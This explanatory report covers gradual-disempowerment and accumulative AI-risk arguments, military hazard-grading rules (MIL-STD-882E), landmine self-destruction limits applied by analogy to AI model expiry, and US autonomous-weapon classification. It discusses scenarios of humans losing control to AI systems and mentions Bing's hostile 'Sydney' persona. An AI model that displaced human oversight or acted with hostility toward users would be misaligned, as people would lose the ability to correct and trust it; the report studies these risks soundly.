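Once accumulated damage passes some threshold, a society can no longer repair it fast enough, and the damage causes further damage. A society may stay below this threshold for years until a shock pushes it over, even though a less damaged society would have withstood the same shock.

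Kasirzadeh illustrates the pathway with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Many people censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching. (The figures belong to a thought experiment and are not forecasts.)

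Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse during the blackouts, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people don't trust the authorities trying to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications also start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

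The trigger in this scenario, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster for any society, so a reader could reasonably count it as a decisive event. The scenario is accumulative because it implies that a healthier society would have recovered from the attack that causes the society of 2040 to collapse.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world economy recovered.

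### A threshold that nobody has measured

The hypothesis depends on a threshold that Kasirzadeh does not estimate. She suggests that researchers could estimate it using past cases, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but leaves this to later work.

A small model shows how a threshold could arise and why it would be hard to see. Suppose that institutions repair half of any small amount of damage each year. As damage builds up, courts and regulators become overloaded, so the share they repair falls by half a percentage point for each unit outstanding. If D units are outstanding, the yearly repair is:

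D × (0.5 − 0.005 × D)

Repair peaks at 12.5 units a year when 50 units of damage are unrepaired. Beyond that, more damage leads to less repair. All the numbers are illustrative.

| New damage per year | Damage settles at | Threshold beyond which it keeps growing | Largest sudden shock society can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 20 units | 80 units | 60 units |
| 12 units | 40 units | 60 units | 20 units |
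| 13 units | Never settles | Already past it | None |

When new damage rises from 8 to 12 units a year, the outstanding damage doubles and then levels off. The largest shock that society can absorb shrinks by two-thirds, even though an observer might find the level of damage tolerable. At 13 units a year, the damage never levels off.

The model has a threshold only because it assumes that damage weakens society's ability to repair itself. If people instead respond to growing damage by hiring more judges and building better defences, a larger share of the damage is repaired and society becomes less likely to collapse. Evidence about which effect is stronger would help settle the argument more than further scenarios would, but Kasirzadeh offers none that is specific to AI.

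### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any crisis. People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also serve people because they cannot run without human labour, thought and cooperation. For example, a government that ruins its citizens loses its taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

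For over a century, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, has gone to workers as pay in the United States. Workers spend much of that money, so companies have a reason to make what workers want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. An AI system that could do almost any mental work would leave people fewer other jobs to move to. Companies that insisted on human oversight might lose to rivals that didn't. Ordinary customers would also have less influence as wages shrank.

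Culture has similarly depended on people. Ideas spread through human minds, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful belief could keep spreading whatever happened to its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a mild early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

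States need people to pay taxes, run offices and keep order. Even a dictator depends on police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run largely by AI to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less need to listen to anyone else. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their case doesn't show what would happen if the state no longer needed them.

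People could lose influence only relative to AI systems, which might make a growing share of the decisions even as people grew richer. The loss could also be absolute, so that people struggled to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### How one loss leads to others

Using one of the three systems to make up for another's failure can create new risks. If wages fall, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. A state could also shield its citizens from AI propaganda, but the power to do so would let it decide what voters read.

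Economic power can also corrupt the other two systems directly. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have similar means and motives, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares the usual answers to a shell game. People asked about lost wages point to the state, people asked about the state point to democratic culture, and people asked about culture return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but a falling need for people would weaken the economy, the state and culture at the same time.

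This argument depends on people losing economic and political power in overlapping periods. If AI replaced most workers decades before it could replace officials and soldiers, citizens would still have political power to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the losses to overlap, such as military competition between states, but no timetable.

### How a choice becomes locked in

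Lock-in occurs when an early choice becomes hard or impossible to reverse, usually because so much else has adapted to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The British Parliament settled a conflict between rival gauges in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make the British standard the norm there too. Once tracks and trains fit one gauge, a country can change it only by replacing both. This lock-in does little harm, since a single standard lets trains run everywhere.

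Dependence on AI could become locked in through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. When students and employers expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop investing in the skills for it, even if AI cannot yet do the work. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

Suppose a country has 10,000 specialists who each train for 10 years and work for 35. Expecting AI to replace them, it stops admitting students. For the next ten years, when the decision would be easiest to reverse, staffing figures show no decline because students already in training continue to graduate. If the country then decides that the AI is inadequate and reopens admissions at the old level, it must wait another ten years for new graduates. By then only about 7,100 specialists are left, and the number stays there for a further 25 years unless the country trains more people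 than before.

A country can recover from this shortage, although slowly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a lock-in that would be harder to escape. Once AI systems allocate public resources, institutions may treat human judgement as a costly bottleneck and remove it. In the paper's account, the loss is irreversible when people can no longer contest the decisions. Unlike a skills shortage, this lock-in would remove people's means of demanding a correction. The scenario is also more speculative, since it assumes AI systems with far more authority than governments give them today.

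### Whether society would correct itself

Jedlička argues that both accounts, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, model only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how often people have resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier protesters did.

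Countries would also respond differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour and welfare protections may soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese government can closely control how companies deploy AI. He therefore expects many diverging paths, including open conflict, and thinks a smooth global slide is unlikely.

This criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries within a worsening trend. But she assumes that society becomes less able to recover as damage accumulates, which is the point in dispute.

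The dependence argument is a stronger reply. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it loses its force if AI can do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a state suppress unrest before it grows. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct effect. He also warns that past success may mislead us through survivorship bias, since the societies that failed to correct themselves did not survive.

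*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose power. It expects power to become concentrated in a small group instead. If income stops going to workers, it goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Those owners can use aligned AI systems, meaning ones that do what people intend, to invest their money and warn them of threats to their position. The leaders of a few dominant countries and companies could then agree on limits. In what it describes as rough notes, the post guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

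The two outcomes would feel much the same to most people, but they call for different remedies. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would counter a concentration of wealth but would do little if shareholders had lost control of the companies. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can usually earn more, but a person with only dividends to live on would have no other way to make money if they lost their shares.

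The post also argues that much of the work on a gradual problem can wait, because there will be time to understand it and respond with help from advanced AI. Lock-in is a reason to doubt this, because the country in the earlier example learned of its mistake only after the easiest time to correct it had passed. The shell-games post adds that companies and governments will build the AI systems that are supposed to help, and that weaker AI may already have changed those institutions' incentives by then.

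### What an assessor could observe

Assessors can easily fit almost any trend to these hypotheses. A recession might show that society is weakening, but a boom is also compatible with disempowerment, because people can grow richer as they lose influence. An assessor could treat protests as a sign of strain and their absence as a sign of passivity. Assessors can avoid this by deciding beforehand which readings would count against each hypothesis.

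That requires a clear definition, which researchers don't yet have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment even within military AI. It warns that people may hand over authority before anyone detects the loss, and suggests that studies that track systems over time might reveal it earlier.

Labour's share of GDP is the easiest indicator to obtain. If AI came to do much of the work in an economy and the share still stayed near 60%, that would be strong evidence against the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A fall would be less conclusive, because weaker unions or more powerful employers could also cause one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital.

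An assessor could also measure how much voters still influence policy, to test the claim that states serve people because they need them. The best evidence would come from places where wages and the tax revenue from them had already fallen sharply. If voters there still won redistribution and limits on AI as often as before, the claim would look doubtful. If they began to lose on these issues but not on others, the cause might be lobbying by AI companies rather than the state's declining need for its citizens.

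Individual conversations may provide earlier signs of harm than national statistics. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real use of language models. The concern is that a person may end up with a distorted view of reality or make value judgements that are not authentically their own. The paper does not treat deference to an AI as harmful in itself, since taking good advice can be sensible. If these problems became rarer as people relied more on AI, that would be evidence against a growing loss of influence at the individual level, though people could still lose their jobs or political power.

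The most useful indicator for the accumulative hypothesis may be how long society takes to recover from a shock. In the model above, half the damage from a small extra shock disappears in about 2.3 years when new damage arrives at 8 units a year, but in about 7 years at 12 units a year. Recovery slows well before damage starts to grow out of control. Assessors could record how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to restore service after comparable AI-related failures, and how often a failure spreads from one sector to another. If recovery did not slow and failures did not spread more often over a decade of rapidly growing AI use, the hypothesis would lose much of its support. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor each sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

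## How military safety rules grade hazards that persist

Nobody has measured the point at which accumulated damage from AI might overwhelm a society, but the US military has had written rules for grading hazards in its own equipment since 1969. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. They cover hardware and software from design to disposal, so they apply to hazards that last. But they grade a hazard by how severe and how likely a mishap is, so its duration affects the grade only indirectly. Military rules on chemical agents and landmines classify these weapons directly by how long they stay dangerous.

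### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

An engineer using MIL-STD-882E first identifies the mishaps that a hazard could cause, meaning events that unintentionally kill, injure or sicken people, or damage property or the environment. The engineer then places each mishap in one of four severity categories. A mishap needs to meet only one of a category's criteria to be placed in it.

| Category | People | Environment | Loss |
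|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
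| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The top two categories separate irreversible from reversible environmental damage. A fuel leak that permanently ruins a wetland is Catastrophic, like a death, while one that the owner can clean up is Critical. But the scale has no category for damage that is moderate and irreversible, and it doesn't distinguish damage that takes a month to reverse from damage that takes 50 years. A series of small permanent losses might never reach the top category if engineers graded each one separately.

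The engineer next estimates how likely the mishap is, either over the life of one item, such as a vehicle, or across a fleet. Severity and probability together determine the risk level. The percentages below are examples from an appendix, and programmes don't have to follow them.

| Probability over an item's life | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
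| Frequent: likely to occur often | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: several times | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely at some time | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: may be assumed not to occur | Under 0.0001% | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

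Engineers use a sixth level, Eliminated, only when the hazard is no longer present, so training or protective equipment cannot justify that rating.

Irreversible significant environmental damage gets a higher risk grade than reversible damage in only two of the five rows. If the damage is Occasional, the risk is High when the damage is irreversible and Serious when it is reversible. If the damage is Remote, the risk is Serious when it is irreversible and Medium when it is reversible.

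The Remote row spans a thousandfold range, so a hazard can become hundreds of times more likely without changing grade. The words also match the percentages poorly. If the percentage refers to an item's whole life, a mishap that is "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" should have a chance well above 1%. But the percentage may not refer to the whole life, because the appendix lets engineers count mishaps per item, per flight hour, per mile driven or per year of service, among other units, and the choice of unit can decide the grade.

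### Who may accept a risk

MIL-STD-882E allows a programme to expose people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, even one with a High risk, once an official has formally accepted the risk. Higher risks need more senior officials, and the Defense Department's acquisition policy determines who can accept each level. Under the policy in force in 2012, the head of acquisition in each service accepted High risks, an executive responsible for a group of programmes accepted Serious ones, and the manager of each programme accepted the rest. A representative of the system's users must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

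Local rules can change this arrangement. At one test complex, the Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP* relabels MIL-STD-882E's Serious risks as Medium, and a group or division commander or director there can approve them without consulting anyone outside the complex. The supplement also requires a yearly review of High risks. This is stricter than the standard's general requirements, which call for a new acceptance when field data show that a risk is higher than expected but set no deadline for checking.

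Programmes must also try to reduce risks in a fixed order of preference. They look first for a design that removes the hazard, then for changes that make it less likely or less severe, then for engineered safety devices, and then warning devices. Signs, procedures and training come last. This order suits long-lived hazards because it puts most active controls last.

### The edition in force

GlobalSpec's catalogue of technical standards lists MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the active edition (*Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023). The listing was unchanged in June 2026.

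Change 1 came out of a Pentagon plan to reduce harm to civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the plan called for safety reviews to consider features such as ways to make a weapon safe, abort it after launch or adjust its explosive yield. Making a weapon safe would shorten the time it remains a hazard. The changes that Hales lists are more modest. They add a definition of civilian harm, which extends to the services civilian life depends on, and an instruction for programmes to identify any requirements on the subject. None of them alters the severity categories or the matrix.

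A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021. The working group in charge identified 31 outside standards as possible replacements, found one worth evaluating in full, and rejected it in December 2022. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, told a defence industry conference that a technical team had listed 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The group could still recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting something else. A new edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if the Department of Defense approved a revision. The group includes the Pentagon's office for AI. On a web page about system safety, the department calls it imperative to develop the discipline further for autonomous systems and AI.

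### Why software gets a different test

Engineers can count how often a pump fails and use the record to predict the next failure. Software offers no such record, because each program is usually written for one application. The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. MIL-STD-882E therefore grades software by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has over hardware. (The categories of weapon autonomy in other Pentagon rules are separate.)

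| Software control category | What the software does | Work required if a mishap could be Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or shows information that an operator must act on at once | The same as for category 1 |
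| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | The same, without analysis of the code |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

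The required work reflects how carefully to examine the software, not how dangerous it is. But if a programme skips any of the work listed in the last column for categories 1 and 2, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. Its manager must then pay for the missing analysis or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

### A component that drifts after fielding

Suppose a drone carries an AI component that labels vehicles as military or civilian, and a person confirms each attack. If the label is wrong and the person misses the error, civilians may die, so the severity is Catastrophic. After the drone is fielded, the error rate gradually rises even though the software has not changed, because the enemy has repainted its vehicles and the landscape no longer resembles the component's training images.

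In this illustrative example, each drone has a 0.008% chance of causing a fatal mishap in its first year. The yearly chance stays the same without drift, but with drift it rises by 0.008 percentage points a year, to 0.016% in the second year and 0.024% in the third. The table adds up the chances over the drone's service life and applies the appendix's example ranges.

| Assumed service life | Without drift | With drift |
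|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.024%: Remote, Serious risk | 0.048%: Remote, Serious risk |
| 5 years | 0.04%: Remote, Serious risk | 0.12%: Occasional, High risk |
| 10 years | 0.08%: Remote, Serious risk | 0.44%: Occasional, High risk |
| 20 years | 0.16%: Occasional, High risk | 1.7%: Probable, High risk |

The drifting component is a Serious risk if the drone serves for three years and a High risk if it serves for five. Even a component that doesn't drift becomes a High risk if the assumed life rises from 10 years to 20. If an official accepts a Serious risk on the basis of a short service life and the armed forces then keep the drones longer, they take on a greater risk than the official accepted.

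Counting risk per flight hour would hide most of this. If each drone flies 200 hours a year, its first-year risk is 0.00004% per hour, which is Improbable and so a Medium risk. With drift, the risk passes 0.0001% (one in a million) per hour in the third year and becomes Serious. At the same rate of drift, it would take about 2,500 more years to become High, because the hourly figure doesn't account for how many hours the drone will fly.

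Mishap reports would reveal the drift too late. In a fleet of 500 drifting drones, the expected number of fatal mishaps over the first five years is 0.6, with about a 55% chance of none. The programme would have to keep testing the component on new pictures to see its error rate rise. Under MIL-STD-882E, programmes should consider changes in missions, users and equipment throughout a system's life, but the standard doesn't prescribe a test of this kind.

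A congressional draft for the 2027 defence authorisation bill, released in May 2026, would add a duty to report such problems (Brown, 2026, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*). According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, reportable incidents would include a material decline in an AI system's performance, even if it had not yet hurt anyone, though someone would first have to notice the decline.

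The software categories do not reflect drift. If the drone also has a second sensor that checks each label, the component arguably belongs in category 3, and it stays there however many mistakes it makes, because its control over the weapon has not changed. The category could still become wrong if operators who have seen thousands of correct labels begin to approve them automatically, because the human check would then give less protection than the engineers assumed. Moving the component to category 2 would add an analysis of its code, but this would help little because the model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights.

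### The dispute over separate thresholds for AI

MIL-STD-882E is difficult to apply to AI, which is one reason developers have proposed their own methods. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argue that these methods weaken defence standards. They observe that no legislature or international body has settled how much risk from AI is acceptable, and say that AI companies and safety organisations now decide this themselves.

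Khlaaf and Myers West attribute this weakening largely to changes in vocabulary. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings, but AI developers often use the word for how well a model follows human intentions or how capable it is. They have also loosened the meaning of terms such as "safety case", traditionally a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model can then appear to meet established standards without being tested against them. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and warn that it could spread to civilian systems, since military and civilian standards influence each other.

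Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and society should decide what level is acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He was working during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why competition with China should excuse lower standards now.

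According to Khlaaf and Myers West, supporters of faster fielding believe the United States must adopt AI quickly to keep its military lead over China. Delay can lead to deaths. Soldiers may have to keep using equipment that makes more mistakes, and developers learn less about how a new system behaves in the field. If a component identifies vehicles better than a tired soldier does, withholding it until it meets an absolute limit could put civilians in more danger.

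Khlaaf and Myers West reply that AI's military benefits are unproven and that unreliable systems would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. They also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. In the drone fleet, for example, 500 copies of one component might all make the same mistake on the same morning if the enemy found a paint pattern that fooled it, which is unlikely to happen with 500 soldiers.

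The existing rules already allow a programme to move quickly. The Department of Defense aims for acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost, and a senior official can accept a High risk if the need is urgent, but has to sign for it. Khlaaf and Myers West are most persuasive on this point, since a new scale that rated the same system as safe would remove the need for a signature. They are less persuasive in presenting the established thresholds as settled, because programmes can tailor the definitions in MIL-STD-882E with approval, whether or not they involve AI, as the test complex did when it renamed Serious risks.

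How quickly the armed forces field a system should depend on how long its hazards could last. If the drone component performs badly, they can ground the fleet and lose only time and money. Early fielding is harder to justify for a system they could not withdraw.

### Chemical agents that remain on the ground

Armies have long sorted chemical agents into persistent and non-persistent ones. GulfLINK's *Glossary*, a Defense Department web page that reproduces definitions from an Army manual, defines a persistent agent as one that remains a hazard "for considerable periods after delivery". Such an agent may stay on surfaces and harm anyone who touches it, or evaporate so slowly that people breathe it in long after the attack.

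*Persistency of Contamination*, an Army training text, classes contamination as persistent for planning purposes if it lasts 10 minutes or longer, and as non-persistent if it lasts less than that. Ten minutes is very short for a long-lived hazard, but the limit suits the decision a commander has to make, because troops can usually wait for non-persistent contamination to disperse, whereas persistent contamination usually requires some cleaning.

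The classes do not measure how deadly an agent is. Armies class sarin, a nerve agent, as non-persistent, but it can kill within minutes. Soldiers must remove any contamination from their skin immediately, whichever class it belongs to. Persistence also depends on the weather and on how the attacker delivers the agent, so some nerve agents that armies class as non-persistent can linger for hours or days. Army instructors therefore teach the two terms as descriptions of tactical use, not as technical categories.

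A similar label for AI would also have to depend on circumstances, since an armed force can delete a model from a locked computer on its own base but not from the internet.

### Mines with a time limit

International law limits how long some landmines may work. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, usually called Amended Protocol II, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It requires two safeguards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets. A self-destruction mechanism must destroy at least 90% of activated mines within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

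If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and 10 after 120. The backup is self-deactivation, in which the mine permanently runs out of something it needs, such as battery power. If the two mechanisms fail independently, and self-destruction only just meets its limit, the backup must work in 99% of the mines that remain:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

We can compare minefields by counting mine-days, with one working mine for one day as the unit. Suppose that all 10,000 mines last 30 days, 1,000 last until day 120, and the final 10 work for 30 years. The total is about 498,000 mine-days, compared with 109.5 million if all of them worked for 30 years. The limits remove more than 99.5% of the hazard. But the last 10 mines still contribute over 108,000 mine-days, more than the 1,000 mines contribute between days 30 and 120. (The 30-year life is illustrative.)

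Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless they are inside a marked area that the army fences and monitors. The army must also clear these mines before it abandons the area, or hand the area to another state that accepts the duty. Commanders can therefore choose between a mechanism inside the mine and active control around it. Active control is more fragile, and the treaty releases an army from these duties if an enemy attack forces it out.

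The limits leave some dangers in place. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, and a person clearing a field cannot safely assume that it is harmless. The limits require scattered anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and they set no percentages for these mines. States have tried to agree on stricter limits, but the "active life" of such mines was one of the two most controversial issues at talks in 2006, according to a document published by UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

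### Recording and clearing what remains

Amended Protocol II also requires the parties to a conflict to record where they put their mines. For a minefield laid by hand, they must record its position relative to at least two reference points, the number and type of mines, the date they were laid and their expected life. For scattered mines, they must record the estimated area and the self-destruction period. Once active hostilities end, the parties must use these records to protect civilians and must share the records with the other side, although they may withhold some while either side's troops remain on the other's territory.

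Records can be lost or may never have existed. The *MOTAPM Meeting Report* (2016) from GICHD, a humanitarian demining centre in Geneva, notes that non-state armed groups are less likely than state forces to record anti-vehicle mines. As a second safeguard, the treaty therefore requires anti-personnel mines to give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that of 8 grams of iron, so that deminers can find them without a map.

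The party that controls the land after the fighting is responsible for clearing it. If another party laid the mines, that party must offer technical and material help as far as the controlling party allows. Protocol V to the same convention, adopted in 2003, extends the recording and clearance duties to other explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells and abandoned ammunition. GICHD's *Mine Action and the Implementation of CCW Protocol V* (2008) distinguishes the protocol's legal obligations from its technical annex, which is not binding.

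Many states considered time limits inadequate. According to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, the failure to agree on a total ban in 1996 led to the Ottawa Convention, which prohibits all anti-personnel mines, however briefly they work. The United States has not joined the convention. When it agreed in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, it described them as "non-persistent" because their batteries would run out within two weeks.

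In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, citing the threat from Russia. All five are parties to Amended Protocol II. The Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, also lists Ukraine and the United States as parties. Once a state leaves the Ottawa ban, the protocol's 30-day and 120-day limits again determine which anti-personnel mines it may scatter.

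### Self-destruction and clearance for AI

A captured drone resembles an unexploded mine in some ways. If it comes down intact, the enemy may recover the AI model inside, copy it and study it for weaknesses. Designers could limit this danger by making the drone erase its model after 30 days without a renewal signal. As a backup, they could encrypt the model and keep the key in a chip that loses its memory when its battery dies.

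The backup would work much like a mine's self-deactivation, because the loss of the key is physical and permanent. An expiry date set only in software would be weaker, for the same reason as with agents. Neither safeguard would help if someone already had an unencrypted copy of the model.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 would also mean something different for software. A manufacturer can test a sample of mines, and mines usually fail for separate reasons, such as a faulty fuse in one and damp in another. Copies of a program are identical, so they share any programming error. If there is a 0.1% chance that an error disables the expiry mechanism in all 10,000 copies, the expected number of survivors is 10, as for the mines, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000.

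Even a few surviving copies of a model can restore the original number. Ten mines can cause at most 10 explosions, whereas 10 copies of a model become more than 10,000 if every holder makes one new copy in each of 10 rounds. The remainder permitted for mines would therefore be too large for software that people can copy. Designers would have to prevent copying or aim for no surviving copies.

Record-keeping would be easier to carry over, at least inside the armed forces. MIL-STD-882E already requires each programme to keep a hazard tracking system. If the programme added the location, version and expiry date of every copy of a model, investigators would know which copies a lost drone had carried. A thief would not update the register, just as armed groups often fail to map their mines. Developers could put a hidden identifying pattern in the model to serve the same purpose as the 8 grams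 of iron, but investigators would need access to the computer holding the copy to look for it, and whoever held the copy might have removed the pattern by retraining the model.

An armed force could clear a model from its own networks by deleting every copy, cancelling the keys and checking the backups. Elsewhere, it would need each computer's owner to cooperate. Deminers can search a field strip by strip and declare it safe, and it stays safe unless someone lays new mines or a flood washes old ones in. However, the same model can be copied back onto a cleared network within hours.

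Expiry can also shut down a system that is still needed, such as air-defence software during an attack. Renewal signals are most likely to fail in wartime, when the enemy is jamming communications. Designers would have to decide in advance whether a system that loses contact should stop or carry on, and people could die either way.

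## How militaries classify AI

Most military rules on AI weapons classify them by the part people play in an attack. Whether a weapon that loses contact should stop or carry on depends on how much its owners let it do without a person. Other schemes classify AI by the task the software performs or by the consequences of using it.

A loitering munition shows how these schemes differ. It is a small armed drone that circles an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. Suppose one carries a model trained on pictures to recognise tanks. The model may stay in service for years, and its makers may retrain it several times. An enemy may capture it.

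### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition, contains the main US rules on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets after activation without further operator intervention. If it is designed so that operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. People often describe semi-autonomous systems as having a human "in the loop" and supervised ones as having a human "on the loop", but the directive uses neither phrase.

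Many cases depend on whether the operator has selected a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, or only a type of target, such as a model of tank. If the operator sees a column of tanks on video and sends a munition to attack it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even though its software tracks the tanks and times the strike. If the operator tells the munition to find and destroy any tank of a certain model within five kilometres, it is autonomous. The two weapons can have the same airframe, explosive and recognition model.

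The semi-autonomous class also includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch without further help from the operator. They qualify if the crew's tactics and procedures maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will encounter only targets the operator chose. A weapon's class can therefore depend on how well its crew follows procedures.

Other countries classify AI differently. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

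The directive does not apply to mines or unexploded ordnance, two of the longest-lasting hazards of war. Amended Protocol II covers mines. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. The cyber exemption matters more for long-lived risk because a hacking program, unlike a tank-hunting drone, may copy itself to other computers.

### Approval before development and before fielding

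Most autonomous weapons need senior Pentagon approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The head of research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the head of acquisition the second.

The officials who approve development look mainly at the design and the plans. The weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive never defines. Its design and intended use must account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, officials check how the weapon performed in realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures. They also check that its operators have adequate training and that there is a system for monitoring it in service.

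The U.S. Department of Defense exempts some weapons from this senior review, although they still go through the ordinary acquisition process:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if they select only objects such as incoming missiles and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
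- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming electronics

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The loitering munition is exempt if it can attack only targets that an operator has selected. If it also has a mode that hunts for tanks by itself, the whole system needs both approvals, however rarely crews use that mode. The directive requires the same senior review for turning an existing weapon into an autonomous one, unless the new use is itself exempt. This rule also covers a manufacturer that tries to avoid the delay by adding the hunting mode later through a software update.

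### Limits on time, area and change

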